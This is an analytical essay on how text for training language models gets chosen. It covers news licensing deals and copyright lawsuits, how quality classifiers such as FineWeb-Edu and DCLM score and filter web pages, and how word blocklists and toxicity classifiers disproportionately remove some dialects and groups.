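Lawsuits raise the price of text that would otherwise be nearly free. US law lets the owner of a registered copyright claim damages without proving a loss, normally at least $750 per work. The New York Times and the other news plaintiffs are suing OpenAI over 10.8 million works, as Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*. At $750 each, the damages would be $8.1 billion. If OpenAI thought it had a 10 percent chance of losing that much, it should be willing to pay up to $810 million to avoid the risk. The damages could be much lower, since a court might count each newspaper issue as one work.

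The threat is much weaker if a publisher has not registered its articles. A publisher that had not registered before the copying began normally cannot claim these damages and must prove an actual loss instead. Large publishers are more likely to have staff who register articles routinely, so the law probably widens the gap between their prices and those of small newspapers.

For this reason, *A Sustainable AI Economy Needs Data Deals That Work for Generators* (2026) treats several existing deals as hedges against lawsuits. A licence can also protect a developer that loses a case brought by a different publisher. When OpenAI licensed the Associated Press archive, one professor pointed out that the company would still have a large store of reliable news if a court made it delete other publishers' text.

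Publishers often sue one AI company while licensing their work to another. The New York Times licenses its work to Amazon and is suing OpenAI, and News Corp licenses its work to OpenAI and is suing Perplexity. CNN, which has a deal with Meta, sued Perplexity after negotiations between CNN and Perplexity failed. CNN said Perplexity would have to pay, either for a licence or in damages.

Most large publishers sell the same text to more than one AI company. OtterlyAI and PressRanger found that every publisher Microsoft had signed also had a deal with another AI company. These repeated sales probably make the leading corpora more alike, since several developers end up with the same few archives. An exclusive licence would give one developer's models material that its rivals lacked, but it would presumably cost more because the publisher could not sell the text again. Some outlets create a limited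 form of exclusivity by admitting only their licensee's crawler.

Data brokers push prices down because a developer that can buy a copy of an article from a broker has less reason to pay the publisher's price. In *Publishers finally have AI buyers but no say in the price*, Pachal (2026) cites an estimate that brokers have built a $1 billion business from scraped content, with very little of the money reaching newsrooms.

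### Paying by the page

If fixed costs shut out small publishers, automatic contracts could help. In July 2025, the web security company Cloudflare introduced a test version of "pay per crawl". When a crawler requests a page, Cloudflare can reply with a price and an error code meaning "payment required". The crawler gets the page only if it agrees to pay. Cloudflare collects the money and passes it on to the publisher, so a regional newspaper doesn't have to negotiate with OpenAI.

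With Really Simple Licensing (RSL), a website publishes a file that can permit some uses of its content, such as search indexing, and set terms or a price for others, such as training. Like robots.txt, RSL can't block a crawler that ignores it. Publishers can use the same file to join the RSL Collective, which plans to sell AI companies access to all its members' content for a single price.

Many publishers have joined these schemes, but there is much less evidence that they are being paid. When its co-founder spoke to the Reuters Institute in 2026, the RSL Collective had about 1,500 media members, including the Guardian, the Associated Press and Reddit, but its licence was not yet active. The company ProRata has agreements covering almost 1,500 publications and promises them half its revenue from answers that use their work. As far as Kelly knows, it had not paid them by September 2026.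 It is also hard to find public evidence that any leading developer buys training text through Cloudflare's system.

Yahoo became the first customer of a separate collective licence in November 2026, according to *Yahoo becomes first licensee of "Spotify-like" collective AI content licensing model* (Deck, 2026). Payments depend on how much an AI product uses an article and whether it credits the publisher. Microsoft's marketplace and the British publisher Reach's deal with Amazon also pay by use. Payment by use works well for retrieval, where a company can log each article it fetches, but poorly for training, because there is no agreed way to measure how much one article contributed to a model's answer.

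Other publishers are trying to agree among themselves on terms before they sell. The SPUR coalition, whose founders include the BBC, the Financial Times and the Guardian, is developing common standards for licences, although its members still make their own deals. The New York Times was among a group of new members in October 2026 (Tobitt, 2026, *New York Times among surge of sign-ups to publisher AI coalition SPUR*).

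### How copyright law changes the price of text

Copyright law affects which text language models are trained on because it makes some text cheap and other text expensive. In the United States, most disputes depend on fair use, which allows some copying without permission. Judges consider the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, how much the defendant copied and the effect on the work's market.

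Three rulings from 2025 reached different conclusions about fair use. In *Thomson Reuters v. Ross*, a judge rejected the fair use defense of a company that had used a legal publisher's summaries to build a competing research tool. The tool did not generate text, so the ruling may not apply to chatbots. But it suggests that copying a specialist database is risky for anyone who intends to compete with its owner.

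In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup ruled that training Claude on books was fair use, as was buying printed books and scanning them, but that keeping a permanent library of pirated books was not. Anthropic then agreed to pay $1.5 billion, about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books, to settle the piracy claims. Under this ruling, a developer can train on any book it can buy, for the price of one copy plus scanning. HarperCollins's $5,000 is much more than that, but may be worth paying for a buyer that also wants clean digital files and protection in case another judge rules less favourably.

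In *Kadrey v. Meta*, decided the same week, Judge Vince Chhabria also ruled for the AI company, but largely because the plaintiffs had offered too little evidence of harm. He thought training without permission would often be unlawful, since a model can flood the market with works that compete with the originals. If other judges accept this "market dilution" argument, the most expensive text will be text that models can imitate well enough to replace, such as genre fiction. Court decisions and other public-domain text would stay free.

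*New York Times v. OpenAI* could matter more for news. As of November 2026, both sides were waiting for the judge to decide whether OpenAI's copying was fair use. Rijo reports that the US government has filed a brief backing fair use for AI training. The Wikimedia Foundation has asked to file a brief supporting neither side. It argues that training ChatGPT's models was probably fair use, but that fetching web pages and reproducing them in answers probably is not.

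A complete win for OpenAI would make articles in existing crawls free for training in the United States, and publishers could then charge only for text that crawlers can't reach or for quick and reliable delivery. If the court followed Wikimedia's distinction, developers would pay for retrieval but not for training, which is roughly the arrangement that newer deals are moving toward. A win for the Times would make commercial news expensive for both training and retrieval. Developers would then have a reason to rely more on government documents, openly licensed text and outlets that want AI companies to copy them.

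The suits against Brave concern text that AI developers buy from a third party instead of its publishers. The New York Times and three other newspapers sued the browser company on November 2, 2026. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *New York Times and three other US papers sue Brave* that the newspapers accuse Brave of copying their articles into an index of more than 30 billion pages and selling access to Anthropic, Perplexity, Mistral, xAI and Cohere. They also say that Brave has never disclosed its crawler's name, so publishers can't refuse it in robots.txt. A win for the newspapers will make buying text this way riskier and probably more expensive. If Brave wins, AI companies could still buy access to a publisher's articles this way even if the publisher blocks all of their crawlers.

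By default, European Union law lets commercial developers copy text for data mining if they can lawfully access it. Owners can reserve their rights, which for online text requires a machine-readable opt-out. Under the AI Act, developers of general-purpose models must also have a policy for respecting these opt-outs. Many owners may not know that they can opt out, which leaves their text free to use. Neutral news outlets refuse AI crawlers far more often than partisan ones, so the free text probably leans towards partisan outlets.

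The timing of an opt-out can also matter. DPCMO says that publishers could not opt out until the rule entered Danish law in the summer of 2023, and that OpenAI trained on Danish articles until at least the summer of 2024.

### Do licensed outlets gain influence?

In Herman and Chomsky's model, the high cost of running a newspaper concentrates ownership of the press among wealthy people with similar interests. Licensing could have a comparable effect if AI companies paid the largest media groups and then gave their text more weight. There is some evidence that such text gets more weight in chatbots' answers, but none that licensing has increased its weight in training corpora.

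No leading developer publishes the weights it gives to individual news outlets. Bécsi Napló's *OpenAI and Axel Springer strike* recounts a publishers' trade group's claim, made in October 2023, that popular training datasets favoured publishers' content over generic web text by a factor of five to almost 100. At that time OpenAI had licensed the Associated Press but almost no other news publisher. If the figures are right, developers valued publishers' text before they paid for it.

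Bridgman and Owen's audit also shows that a publisher's text can reach a model without a licence. They asked models from four companies about 2,267 Canadian news stories, with web search switched off. No Canadian news organisation had a licensing deal with a major AI company. When asked about stories from before their training cutoff, the companies' most capable models showed at least partial knowledge in 76 percent of their answers, and 48 percent of the answers that showed knowledge were accurate. For later stories, accuracy was only 7 percent. The models had evidently learned a lot of Canadian news in training, although some of it may have come from news agencies or Wikipedia.

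Licensed text is also a small part of a modern corpus. At 800 tokens each, the 10.8 million works in the Times case would come to about 8.6 billion tokens, or 0.06 percent of the 15 trillion that Apertus was trained on. Doubling their weight would barely change the corpus, but it could change what a model learns about a subject that few other sources cover.

The best evidence on chatbot answers comes from OtterlyAI and PressRanger, which sell tools for getting companies mentioned by chatbots and journalists. They found that cited news pages from OpenAI's licensed publishers averaged 10.2 citations on ChatGPT, 48 percent more than the 6.9 for pages from unlicensed publishers. Popularity could explain this, since OpenAI signs well-known outlets. Publishers that signed only with OpenAI allow a better comparison. Their pages got 112 percent more citations than unlicensed pages on ChatGPT, but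 only 45 percent more on other products. Relative to unlicensed publishers, they therefore did about 1.5 times as well on ChatGPT as elsewhere ($2.12/1.45 \approx 1.46$).

This suggests that the licence, or something that comes with it, makes a difference. The advantage may come from access, because some of these publishers probably block OpenAI's competitors. OtterlyAI and PressRanger found no similar advantage for publishers licensed by Google or Perplexity. They describe their results as association, not causation, and comparing each outlet's citations before and after it signed would be more convincing.

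A German study gives weaker support. According to The Decoder, researchers in Hamburg collected more than 24,000 of ChatGPT's answers to news questions, some from its website and others through the interface for software developers. *ChatGPT as a news recommender system* reports in its abstract that licensed outlets appeared more often in the website's answers. But the website's answers also followed mainstream popularity more closely, which could explain why licensed outlets appeared more often.

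British figures are harder to interpret. In an analysis by the Institute for Public Policy Research (IPPR), a think tank, the Guardian, which has a deal with OpenAI, appeared in 58 percent of ChatGPT's answers, while the BBC, which blocks OpenAI, did not appear. But *ChatGPT's top news sources revealed* notes that Google's Gemini also relied most on the Guardian. The next two outlets on ChatGPT were Reuters and the Independent, according to IPPR's *Revealed* (2026), and Press Gazette lists no OpenAI deal for either. Reuters has said it has other AI deals with confidential terms, so it may have one with OpenAI.

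Concentrated news ownership carries over into AI answers, whether or not licences are responsible. In *Who Owns Digital News, and Who Gets Cited*, Carragher (2026) matched news websites to their owners and measured concentration by squaring each owner's percentage share and adding the results. Four owners with equal shares would score $4 \times 25^2 = 2{,}500$, and a single owner would score 10,000. In the median country, citations by ChatGPT were 1.33 times as concentrated among owners as web traffic was, and citations by Gemini were 1.79 times as concentrated. Some of this concentration may be unavoidable because chatbots cite only a few sources per answer.

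Licensing deals are unlikely to be the main cause of this concentration. OpenAI has signed far more of them than Google, but the citations of Google's Gemini were the most concentrated of the five products in that comparison.

Any advantage from a licence also goes mostly to pages that have little to do with politics. OtterlyAI and PressRanger found that product rankings, buying guides and reviews received 58.8 percent of all citations to licensed publishers. Dated news articles, such as a report on a port strike, received 5.1 percent.

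## How do quality filters decide which text is worth keeping?

Dataset builders discard most of the text that crawlers collect. FineWeb's developers removed duplicates, non-English pages and pages full of repeated or very short lines, which left 15 trillion tokens. According to *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024), a quality classifier then kept 1.3 trillion of those tokens, about 9 percent, to form FineWeb-Edu.

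### How a classifier scores a page

*Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual procedure. Developers choose a small set of reference text that they consider good, such as encyclopedia articles, and an equal number of ordinary web pages. They convert each document into a list of numbers that summarises its content, then train a simple model to tell the two sets apart. The model scores every page in the crawl from 0 to 1, which is its estimate of the chance that the page came from the reference set. Developers discard every page that scores below a threshold they choose.

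If the classifier is as accurate as possible, the score of a page $x$ is

$$s(x)=\frac{p_{\text{ref}}(x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x)+p_{\text{web}}(x)}$$

where $p_{\text{ref}}$ is how common such pages are in the reference text and $p_{\text{web}}$ is how common they are on the ordinary web. A page that is equally common in both scores 0.5. Another page might be half as common as that one in the reference text but only an eighth as common on the web. It scores 0.8, so it ranks higher despite being less typical of the reference text. A high score therefore depends on being unlike the ordinary web as well as on being like the reference text.

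The threshold matters as much as the score. Suppose that staff reporters and dockworkers publish equal amounts of text about port strikes. Each group's scores form a bell curve of the same width, but the reporters' average is 0.3 standard deviations higher. This is a slight difference, and a random page by a dockworker would still outscore a random page by a reporter 42 percent of the time. These are the results at four thresholds:

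| Share of all text kept | Reporters' pass rate | Dockworkers' pass rate | Dockworkers' share of the remaining text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 56% | 61.8% | 50.0% | 45% |
| 20% | 24.2% | 15.9% | 40% |
| 9% | 11.5% | 6.7% | 37% |
| 3% | 4.5% | 2.3% | 34% |

Every row uses the same classifier, but its slight bias toward reporters has more effect as the threshold rises. At roughly FineWeb-Edu's filtering rate, the dockworkers' share falls from half to 37 percent.

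### From Reddit links to model grades

GPT-3's developers used three kinds of reference text to define good writing: Wikipedia, books, and web pages that Reddit users had linked to in posts with at least three upvotes. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) found that 1 percent of the websites in an open copy of the Reddit-linked collection supplied 75 percent of its documents. The largest sources were the BBC, the Guardian, The Washington Post and The New York Times. Reddit's users did not know that their upvotes would be used this way. In 2016, 71 percent of them were male, and 43 percent called themselves liberal, compared with 19 percent conservative.

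FineWeb-Edu's developers replaced the upvotes with a model's grades. They used Meta's Llama 3 to grade 460,000 web pages from 0 to 5 for educational value. To keep it from favouring highly technical pages, such as research paper abstracts, they prompted it to focus on knowledge suitable for primary and middle schools. They then trained a much smaller model to imitate the grades, ran it on all of FineWeb, and kept pages that scored at least 3. A threshold of 2 would have kept 5.4 trillion tokens, about four times as many, according to *GneissWeb* (2025).

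*DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024) introduced the other widely used filter, known as DCLM. *SmolLM2* (2025) describes the filter's reference text as instructions with answers, plus popular posts from a Reddit forum where people explain things in simple terms. *Organize the Web* (Wettig, Lo and colleagues, 2025) reports that most of this text is conversations with GPT-4. A web page therefore gets a high DCLM score partly by reading like a chatbot's answer.

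Open developers still rely on these two filters in 2026, so a few choices from 2024, including one instruction about school-level knowledge, continue to shape new models. *OPEN-1B* (2026) describes a September training run that took about 80 percent of its 450 billion tokens from the web, using FineWeb-Edu and DCLM's filtered corpus instead of filtering the web again. *EngGPT2* (2026) also relied on the quality scores of the datasets it combined. Hernández-Cano and colleagues had earlier used FineWeb-Edu for the Swiss model Apertus, along with a version of DCLM to which FineWeb-Edu's classifier had also been applied.

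The filters that leading laboratories use are much harder to find out about. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) read 55 technical reports on language models for *What Are They Filtering Out?* and found that recent ones tended to describe filtering only in general terms, if at all.

### School newspapers and "about" pages

Gururangan and colleagues rebuilt GPT-3's classifier and ran it on 910,000 articles from 1,410 American high school newspapers. School papers suit this test because they cover many of the same subjects across the country, and researchers can match each school to census data.

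Articles from wealthier, better educated and more urban areas scored higher, but each effect was modest. Doubling local home values raised a school's average score by 1 percentage point. The combined effect is larger. By the researchers' estimates, a school in a wholly rural county where 20 percent of local adults have degrees and the median home costs $150,000 would score about 11 points lower than a similar school in a wholly urban county where 60 percent have degrees and the median home costs $600,000. The rural location accounts for 7 of those points.

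An article's subject mattered more than where its author lived. Opinion pieces about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than pieces about food. Using "I" or "you" lowered the score by 5 points. School and neighbourhood factors together explained only 14 percent of the variation between schools.

In *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) studied a much wider range of writers. They collected 10.3 million websites with an "about" page, identified the topics, occupations and locations mentioned there, and ran ten filters on another page from each site. When they simulated removing the tenth of pages that scored lowest on a copy of GPT-3's classifier, home inspectors lost 33 percent of their pages and estate agents lost 23 percent. When they instead kept only the highest-scoring tenth, news correspondents retained 38 percent of theirs.

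As Lucy and colleagues predicted, people in less prestigious occupations tended to get slightly lower scores. They also expected organisations to score higher than individuals because organisations can afford editors, but every filter scored individuals higher, and nearly all still did when the researchers compared pages on the same topic. Organisations' pages were typically shorter and more repetitive. The researchers also expected a country's economic output to be related to its websites' scores, but found no significant relationship.

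There were still large regional differences, mostly because of the software that developers use to keep only English pages. One such program was 2.4 times as likely to remove pages from East Asia as pages from Northern Europe. Some of the removed pages mixed English with another language. Others contained names of people, places or products that the software misclassified as foreign text, so even a well-written English page could be removed.

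### Audits of newer filters

Wettig and colleagues sorted 200 billion tokens of web text into 24 topics and 24 formats, such as tutorials and comment sections, and recorded what the FineWeb-Edu and DCLM classifiers kept. Both classifiers increased the share of text on science and technology, health, history and politics. DCLM kept far more text on entertainment and games than FineWeb-Edu did, and more comment sections and creative writing. FineWeb-Edu's developers found that their classifier cut pages about business, law, film and travel.

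FineWeb-Edu also favours reference articles and academic writing, so its larger share of pages about politics does not necessarily mean more political argument. Models trained on FineWeb-Edu were worse than models trained on FineWeb at predicting text from Reddit, 4chan and Gab, a social network popular with the far right. They also did worse on a collection of tweets that linguists assembled to study African American English. The filter therefore affects at least how well a model learns informal writing.

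In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) looked for African American Language, a variety of English with its own grammar, in 12 open corpora. An automatic detector found it in 0.03 percent of FineWeb's documents and 0.0009 percent of FineWeb-Edu's, about a thirtieth of that share. The researchers also tested 16 language, toxicity and quality filters on web text. Thirteen gave lower scores to text the detector labelled African American than to text it labelled mainstream white English.

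These results are weaker than they look because the detector made many mistakes. Native speakers checked a sample of its matches in another corpus, C4, and found features of the dialect in fewer than half. The detector was less accurate at higher probabilities. Only 23 percent of the texts it rated above 90 percent contained such features, and many of the false matches were lists of search terms and rappers' names. The test of 16 filters used web text that the detector had rated at 80 percent or higher, so it may partly show that filters remove junk. Comparing the filters' scores on interviews with speakers of both varieties would be a better test.

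Stranisci and Hardmeier trained one quality classifier on Wikipedia and another on Reddit links, then ran both on web text that mentioned people by name. Both removed mentions of Western men at a higher rate than mentions of Western women, although men write most of Wikipedia and posted most of Reddit's links. The Wikipedia classifier removed 15.1 percent of mentions of Western men and 12.7 percent of mentions of Western women, while the Reddit-link classifier removed 44.6 and 33.1 percent. Word blocklists and toxicity filters tend to do the opposite, as Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) also found in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*. A filter's effect on a group is evidently hard to predict from who wrote or chose the reference text.

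Researchers know much less about how filters affect the mix of political viewpoints. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) compares open corpora and suggests that differences in curation may have only a limited effect on their overall political make-up. This is somewhat reassuring, but the corpora could also look alike because their filters select for the same viewpoints. It would be more informative to take pages on the same political subject and compare those that one classifier kept with those it discarded.

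### The case for filtering

Developers can train a model on only a limited number of tokens, so every page of boilerplate takes the place of something more useful. In one test, FineWeb-Edu's developers trained models of 1.7 billion parameters on 350 billion tokens each. Filtering raised the score on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, from 33 to 37 percent, and the score on ARC, a set of school science questions, from 46 to 57 percent. Models trained on Matrix, another open corpus, needed about 300 billion tokens to reach an MMLU score that models trained on FineWeb-Edu reached with 38 billion.

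The discarded pages also mostly seem to be low quality. *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) describes a manual check of the 25 highest-scoring and 25 lowest-scoring pages for several classifiers. The high scorers were informative and well organised, while the low scorers were badly written or had little to say. But the check doesn't cover pages near the threshold, where a classifier's small preference decides which pages are kept.

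A better filter can keep more text. Gowtham, Rupesh and colleagues (2026) report in *FLUX* that their pipeline kept 25 percent more text than DCLM's from the same crawl, and that a model trained on that text matched DCLM's overall score with 34.4 percent less computation.

In all these comparisons, "quality" means whatever raises benchmark scores. FineWeb-Edu's developers chose their threshold partly because it gave the best balance of test results. Textbook-like pages help with exam questions, but other kinds of text help with other tests. Wettig and colleagues searched for the best mix of topics for MMLU and for HellaSwag, which asks what happens next in an ordinary scene. The best mix for MMLU had much more science and technology, while the best mix for HellaSwag had more about hobbies, homes and fashion. Selecting pages with FineWeb-Edu's classifier led to a HellaSwag score 1.5 points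 lower than selecting them at random.

Wettig and colleagues also tested how much of each filter's benefit came simply from changing the mix of topics and formats. They copied the mix that a classifier had produced, but filled each category with random pages. The models had 1 billion parameters and trained on 29 billion tokens:

| How the pages were chosen | MMLU | Average of nine tests |
|---|---|---|
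| At random | 30.3 | 51.6 |
| FineWeb-Edu classifier | 34.3 | 54.2 |
| Random pages in FineWeb-Edu's mix | 33.2 | 53.8 |
| DCLM classifier | 33.4 | 55.1 |
| Random pages in DCLM's mix | 32.0 | 52.8 |

The mix of subjects and genres alone produced 84 percent of FineWeb-Edu's average gain but only 35 percent of DCLM's. FineWeb-Edu's classifier therefore largely selects subjects and genres, and calling this "quality" hides an editorial decision. DCLM's classifier seems to do more to separate good pages from bad ones within a category.

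Nait Saada and colleagues cast further doubt on the idea that filters work by finding text like the reference set. As they raised the threshold, their models usually did better on a science test, but beyond a certain point the models got worse at predicting the reference text. They also built a reference set large enough to train on directly. A model trained on it scored 50.1 percent on the test, while one trained on web pages that a classifier selected using that set scored 53.8 percent. They conclude that most of the value lies in removing bad pages, and they advise against using filters to select a tiny "golden" subset. This suggests that a looser threshold could keep more kinds of writing with little loss in performance, though they didn't test this.

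Benchmarks can't detect the loss of text that they don't test. Deas and colleagues point out that the usual tests, drawn from sources such as exams and video captions, are unlikely to contain African American Language. A developer could remove all of it from the training data without seeing any score fall. *FineVision* (2025) cites an experiment that shows a similar problem in training on captioned images. Keeping only English captions raised scores on Western-centred tests but made the model worse for underrepresented socioeconomic groups.

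The same definition of quality may also not work in every language. *Tahakom LLM Guidelines and Recipes* (2025) describes grading Arabic pages with FineWeb-Edu's original instructions and an Arabic translation of them. The resulting classifier gave the best test scores of the filters its developers compared. But *Assessing the Role of Data Quality in Training Bilingual Language Models* (2025) reports that filtering German text with FineWeb-Edu's kind of reference text did not improve on unfiltered text, while filtering with DCLM's kind did. The researchers suggest their German classifier may have been too small for the task, so the definition may not be the problem.

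### Repetition and rewriting

Developers can train more than once on a page that passes the threshold. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports better results from repeating higher-scoring documents than from treating all the surviving pages equally. In the example of the port strikes, suppose developers keep the top 9 percent of text and train four times on anything in the top 3 percent. The repetition lowers the dockworkers' share from 37 to 35 percent, but the threshold caused most of the overall drop in their share.

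Mixture weights for whole topics can have a larger effect. Wettig and colleagues let a topic's share rise to as much as 6.5 times its original size when searching for a better mix. Combining their preferred mix with FineWeb-Edu's classifier raised the average score from 54.2 to 56.2. *Olmix* (2026) applies similar weights to 24 topics and judges them by 52 tests of mathematics, programming and common-sense questions. If local news doesn't help with any of these tests, a developer who chooses weights by their scores has no reason to give it much weight.

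Some repetition is a side effect of other choices. *OPEN-1B* did not remove the overlap between DCLM and FineWeb-Edu, so a page that both classifiers scored highly can appear at least twice. In the Arabic part of the cross-lingual experiment, keeping only the best tenth left so little text that the researchers had to repeat it ten times to have enough for training.

Developers also use one model to write training text for another. They might give it a web page and ask for a cleaner version, or for questions and answers based on the page. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a Korean model trained on 8.2 trillion tokens, including text that other models generated from chosen source documents. For the latest version, the developers used stronger open models as well as their own.

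Rewriting selects text twice, first in the choice of source documents and again in what the rewritten version leaves out. A model summarizing a dockworker's account of a strike might replace the dialect with standard English, drop an accusation against the port authority, and call the strike a "disruption". If it does this habitually, the same wording and omissions will appear across thousands of rewritten pages, and the next model will learn from them.

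This is plausible given how pretraining works, but the size of the effect is uncertain. Rewriting could even help some writers, since a classifier might keep a cleaner version of a badly formatted page it would have discarded. To measure the effect, researchers could train one model on a set of pages and another on rewritten versions of the same pages, then compare the two models' wording and their answers to political questions. They would also need to repeat the experiment with a different rewriting model, to separate the effects of one particular model from the effects of rewriting in general.

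### A comparison with news sourcing

Herman and Chomsky argue that reporters rely on official sources to reduce how much they have to check. Dataset builders have a similar problem because nobody can check 15 trillion tokens, so they use resemblance to trusted text as an easier substitute.

A quality filter is a poor substitute for checking facts. Gururangan and colleagues ran their copy of GPT-3's quality classifier on about 17,600 news articles and found no significant difference in score between reliable and unreliable outlets. The classifier measured how much an article sounded like professional news, regardless of whether it was true. A port authority's press release about a strike would probably outscore a dockworker's first-person account, even if the dockworker was right.

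Quality classifiers score the text, whereas a reporter judges a source partly by who it is. A dockworker who writes like a journalist can pass the filter without a press office or official standing. This may be one reason individuals did better than organisations in the study by Lucy and colleagues. Classifiers narrow the range of subjects and styles more directly than the range of people.

Developers who reuse the filters from FineWeb-Edu or DCLM also adopt their creators' decisions about what text to leave out. These open corpora have an influence similar to that of a news agency, whose choice of sources affects the hundreds of newspapers that print its reports. A correction to either filter could reach many future models, but only if their developers switched to the new version.

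## What do moderation datasets remove?

Quality classifiers do little to keep abuse out of a corpus. When Stranisci and Hardmeier ran a classifier trained on Wikipedia, it removed 15 percent of the sentences in their sample but kept about 90 percent of the sentences that other tools had flagged as harmful. Developers who want less abuse in their data therefore need a separate filter, and they have often borrowed one from people who moderate search boxes, school networks and newspaper comments.

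Mistakes do little harm in those settings. A search engine that won't suggest a word still lets people type it, a pupil can ask a teacher to unblock a website, and a human moderator can release a comment that software held back. When developers run the same tool on a corpus, a wrongly flagged page is dropped from the corpus and its author never finds out.

### A list of bad words

The best-known word blocklist is the "List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, or Otherwise Bad Words". Shutterstock, a stock-photo company, created it to keep embarrassing words out of a search engine's automatic suggestions. Google researchers then used it to build C4 from Common Crawl's April 2019 pages. They deleted every page that contained any word on the list, whatever the context.

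*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) compared C4 with a version made without the blocklist. The blocklist had cut the corpus from 395 million documents to 365 million, and from 198 billion tokens to 156 billion. It removed 8 percent of the documents but 21 percent of the tokens, so the deleted pages were on average more than three times as long as those kept.

A filter that removes every page containing a listed word is more likely to remove long pages, simply because they contain more words. If a listed word appears by chance once in every 10,000 words, a 400-word page has a 96 percent chance of being kept and a 5,000-word page has a 61 percent chance. A short advertisement is therefore more likely to be kept than a court judgment or a long interview.

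Dodge and colleagues sorted 100,000 of the deleted pages into 50 clusters by vocabulary. Only 16 clusters, with 31 percent of the pages, were largely sexual. Others were about science, medicine, law or politics. Pages that mentioned a sexual orientation were more likely to be deleted than pages that mentioned a race or ethnicity. The researchers read a sample of the deleted pages and judged that 22 percent of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36 percent of those mentioning "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual. Several of these were about same-sex marriage or dating. Most of the sampled pages were offensive or sexual, so the list did remove what its users wanted removed, but it also removed many pages that were neither.

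In the audit's most quoted figures, the list removed 42 percent of documents that a dialect detector labelled African American English, 32 percent of those it labelled Hispanic-aligned and 6.2 percent of those it labelled white-aligned. This is the same unreliable detector that Deas and colleagues checked. In the unfiltered version, nearly 15 percent of the documents it labelled African American English shared a run of eight tokens with hip hop lyrics, which are full of words on the list. The gap for everyday writing is probably smaller than seven to one, though how much smaller is unknown.

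The list also missed many inappropriate texts. The native speakers who checked the detector's matches for Deas and colleagues rated 29 percent of the matches still in C4 as inappropriate for a model to generate. Many of these texts contained listed words with altered spellings or asterisks. The percentage is rough because the speakers rarely agreed on which texts were inappropriate.

Other word lists have similar problems. Stranisci and Hardmeier tested a list of slurs derived from the HateBase database, and its five most frequent matches included "married to" and "of white". The most frequent match for the Shutterstock list was "dick". All the sentences in their sample mentioned people by name, so some of those matches may well have been the name Dick.

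Dodge and colleagues recommended against word blocklists in 2021, but the practice has apparently continued. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) states that most pretraining uses simple filters for particular web addresses or explicit profanity, but the sources it cites for this are from 2020, so the claim is weak evidence about current corpora. The Shutterstock list's influence does persist through C4, which some later corpora include.

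### Website blocklists

The UT1 blocklist, which schools use to control which websites pupils can open, has separate sections for subjects such as adult content, gambling and blogs. Fabrice Prigent updates it two or three times a week, with contributions from people and automated searches. *Towards a Cleaner Document-Oriented Multilingual Crawled Corpus* (2022) describes using the blocklist's adult section, which has about 3.7 million entries, to identify adult pages in OSCAR, a corpus built from Common Crawl.

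*The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) describes how the developers of the corpus behind the Falcon models filtered web pages by address. They combined blocklists covering 4.6 million domains and also scored each address by the words in it, giving more weight to more severe words. This takes very little computation because a developer can discard a page without processing its text.

Blocking by domain can remove a whole site with one decision. The adult section of the UT1 blocklist includes some social networks because their users can post adult material, and a filter that blocks those domains also discards everything else people wrote there. UT1 and Common Crawl are both public, so an audit like the one of C4 would be feasible, but nobody seems to have done one.

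### How people label toxicity

A toxicity classifier scores a whole passage, so it can in principle take context into account. Google released the best-known classifier, Perspective API, in 2017 to help websites find comments that drive other people away. The New York Times planned to use it to open comments on most of its articles. By 2021, Jigsaw, the Google unit responsible for Perspective, was processing about 500 million requests a day, according to OODA Loop.

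Some AI developers have scored training text with Perspective itself. Stranisci and Hardmeier list Google's Gemini as an example. Other developers have trained their own classifiers on comments that Jigsaw published with human labels, as the Allen Institute for AI did for its Dolma corpus.

Perspective defines toxicity as "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable language" that is likely to make someone leave a discussion. Annotators label a comment "very toxic", "toxic", "not sure" or "not toxic". *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (Welbl, Glaese and colleagues, 2021) adapted these instructions to rate text written by models. The 49 annotators were contractors whom Google paid by the hour and trained for about an hour. At least three people rated each passage. The researchers discarded "not sure" ratings, counted "very toxic" and "toxic" as 1 and "not toxic" as 0, and took the average.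 Agreement between annotators was 0.48, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

A classifier trained on such averages learns to predict what share of annotators would object, regardless of who they are. Suppose one annotator in ten knows the slang of a dockworkers' forum. Annotators who know the slang call a certain joke toxic 10 percent of the time, and the rest do so 60 percent of the time. The average is

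$$0.1 \times 0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.6 = 0.55$$

A filter with a threshold of 0.5 deletes the joke, although hardly anyone who understood it objected. Some researchers also discard comments that divide annotators. In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) dropped comments that 10 to 50 percent of annotators had called toxic. This makes sense if disagreement is random error, but it loses information if different groups read the comments differently.

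There is good evidence that moderation datasets are biased against African American English. Sap and colleagues (2019) found that models trained on widely used hate speech datasets were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in African American English. Annotators were less likely to call a tweet offensive if they were told its dialect. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, trained classifiers on five sets of labelled tweets and found racial bias in all five datasets.

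Toxicity labels vary with annotators' politics. *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021) reports two online studies in which more conservative annotators, and those who scored highly on a scale of racist beliefs, were less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic and more likely to rate African American English as toxic. Who labels the data can therefore change how much abuse a filter lets through and how much harmless text it removes.

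Some of the dialect gap could reflect real differences in how often people swear in the sampled tweets, but a result from Welbl and colleagues counts against this as the full explanation. They had a model continue the openings of tweets in both dialects, 25 times each. Perspective scored at least one continuation as toxic for 72 percent of the African American openings and 59 percent of the white-aligned ones. Human raters gave the continuations almost the same average toxicity, 0.11 and 0.10. The measures differ and the human sample was only 100 texts per dialect, but Perspective's scores seem to show a difference between the dialects that is missing from the human ratings.

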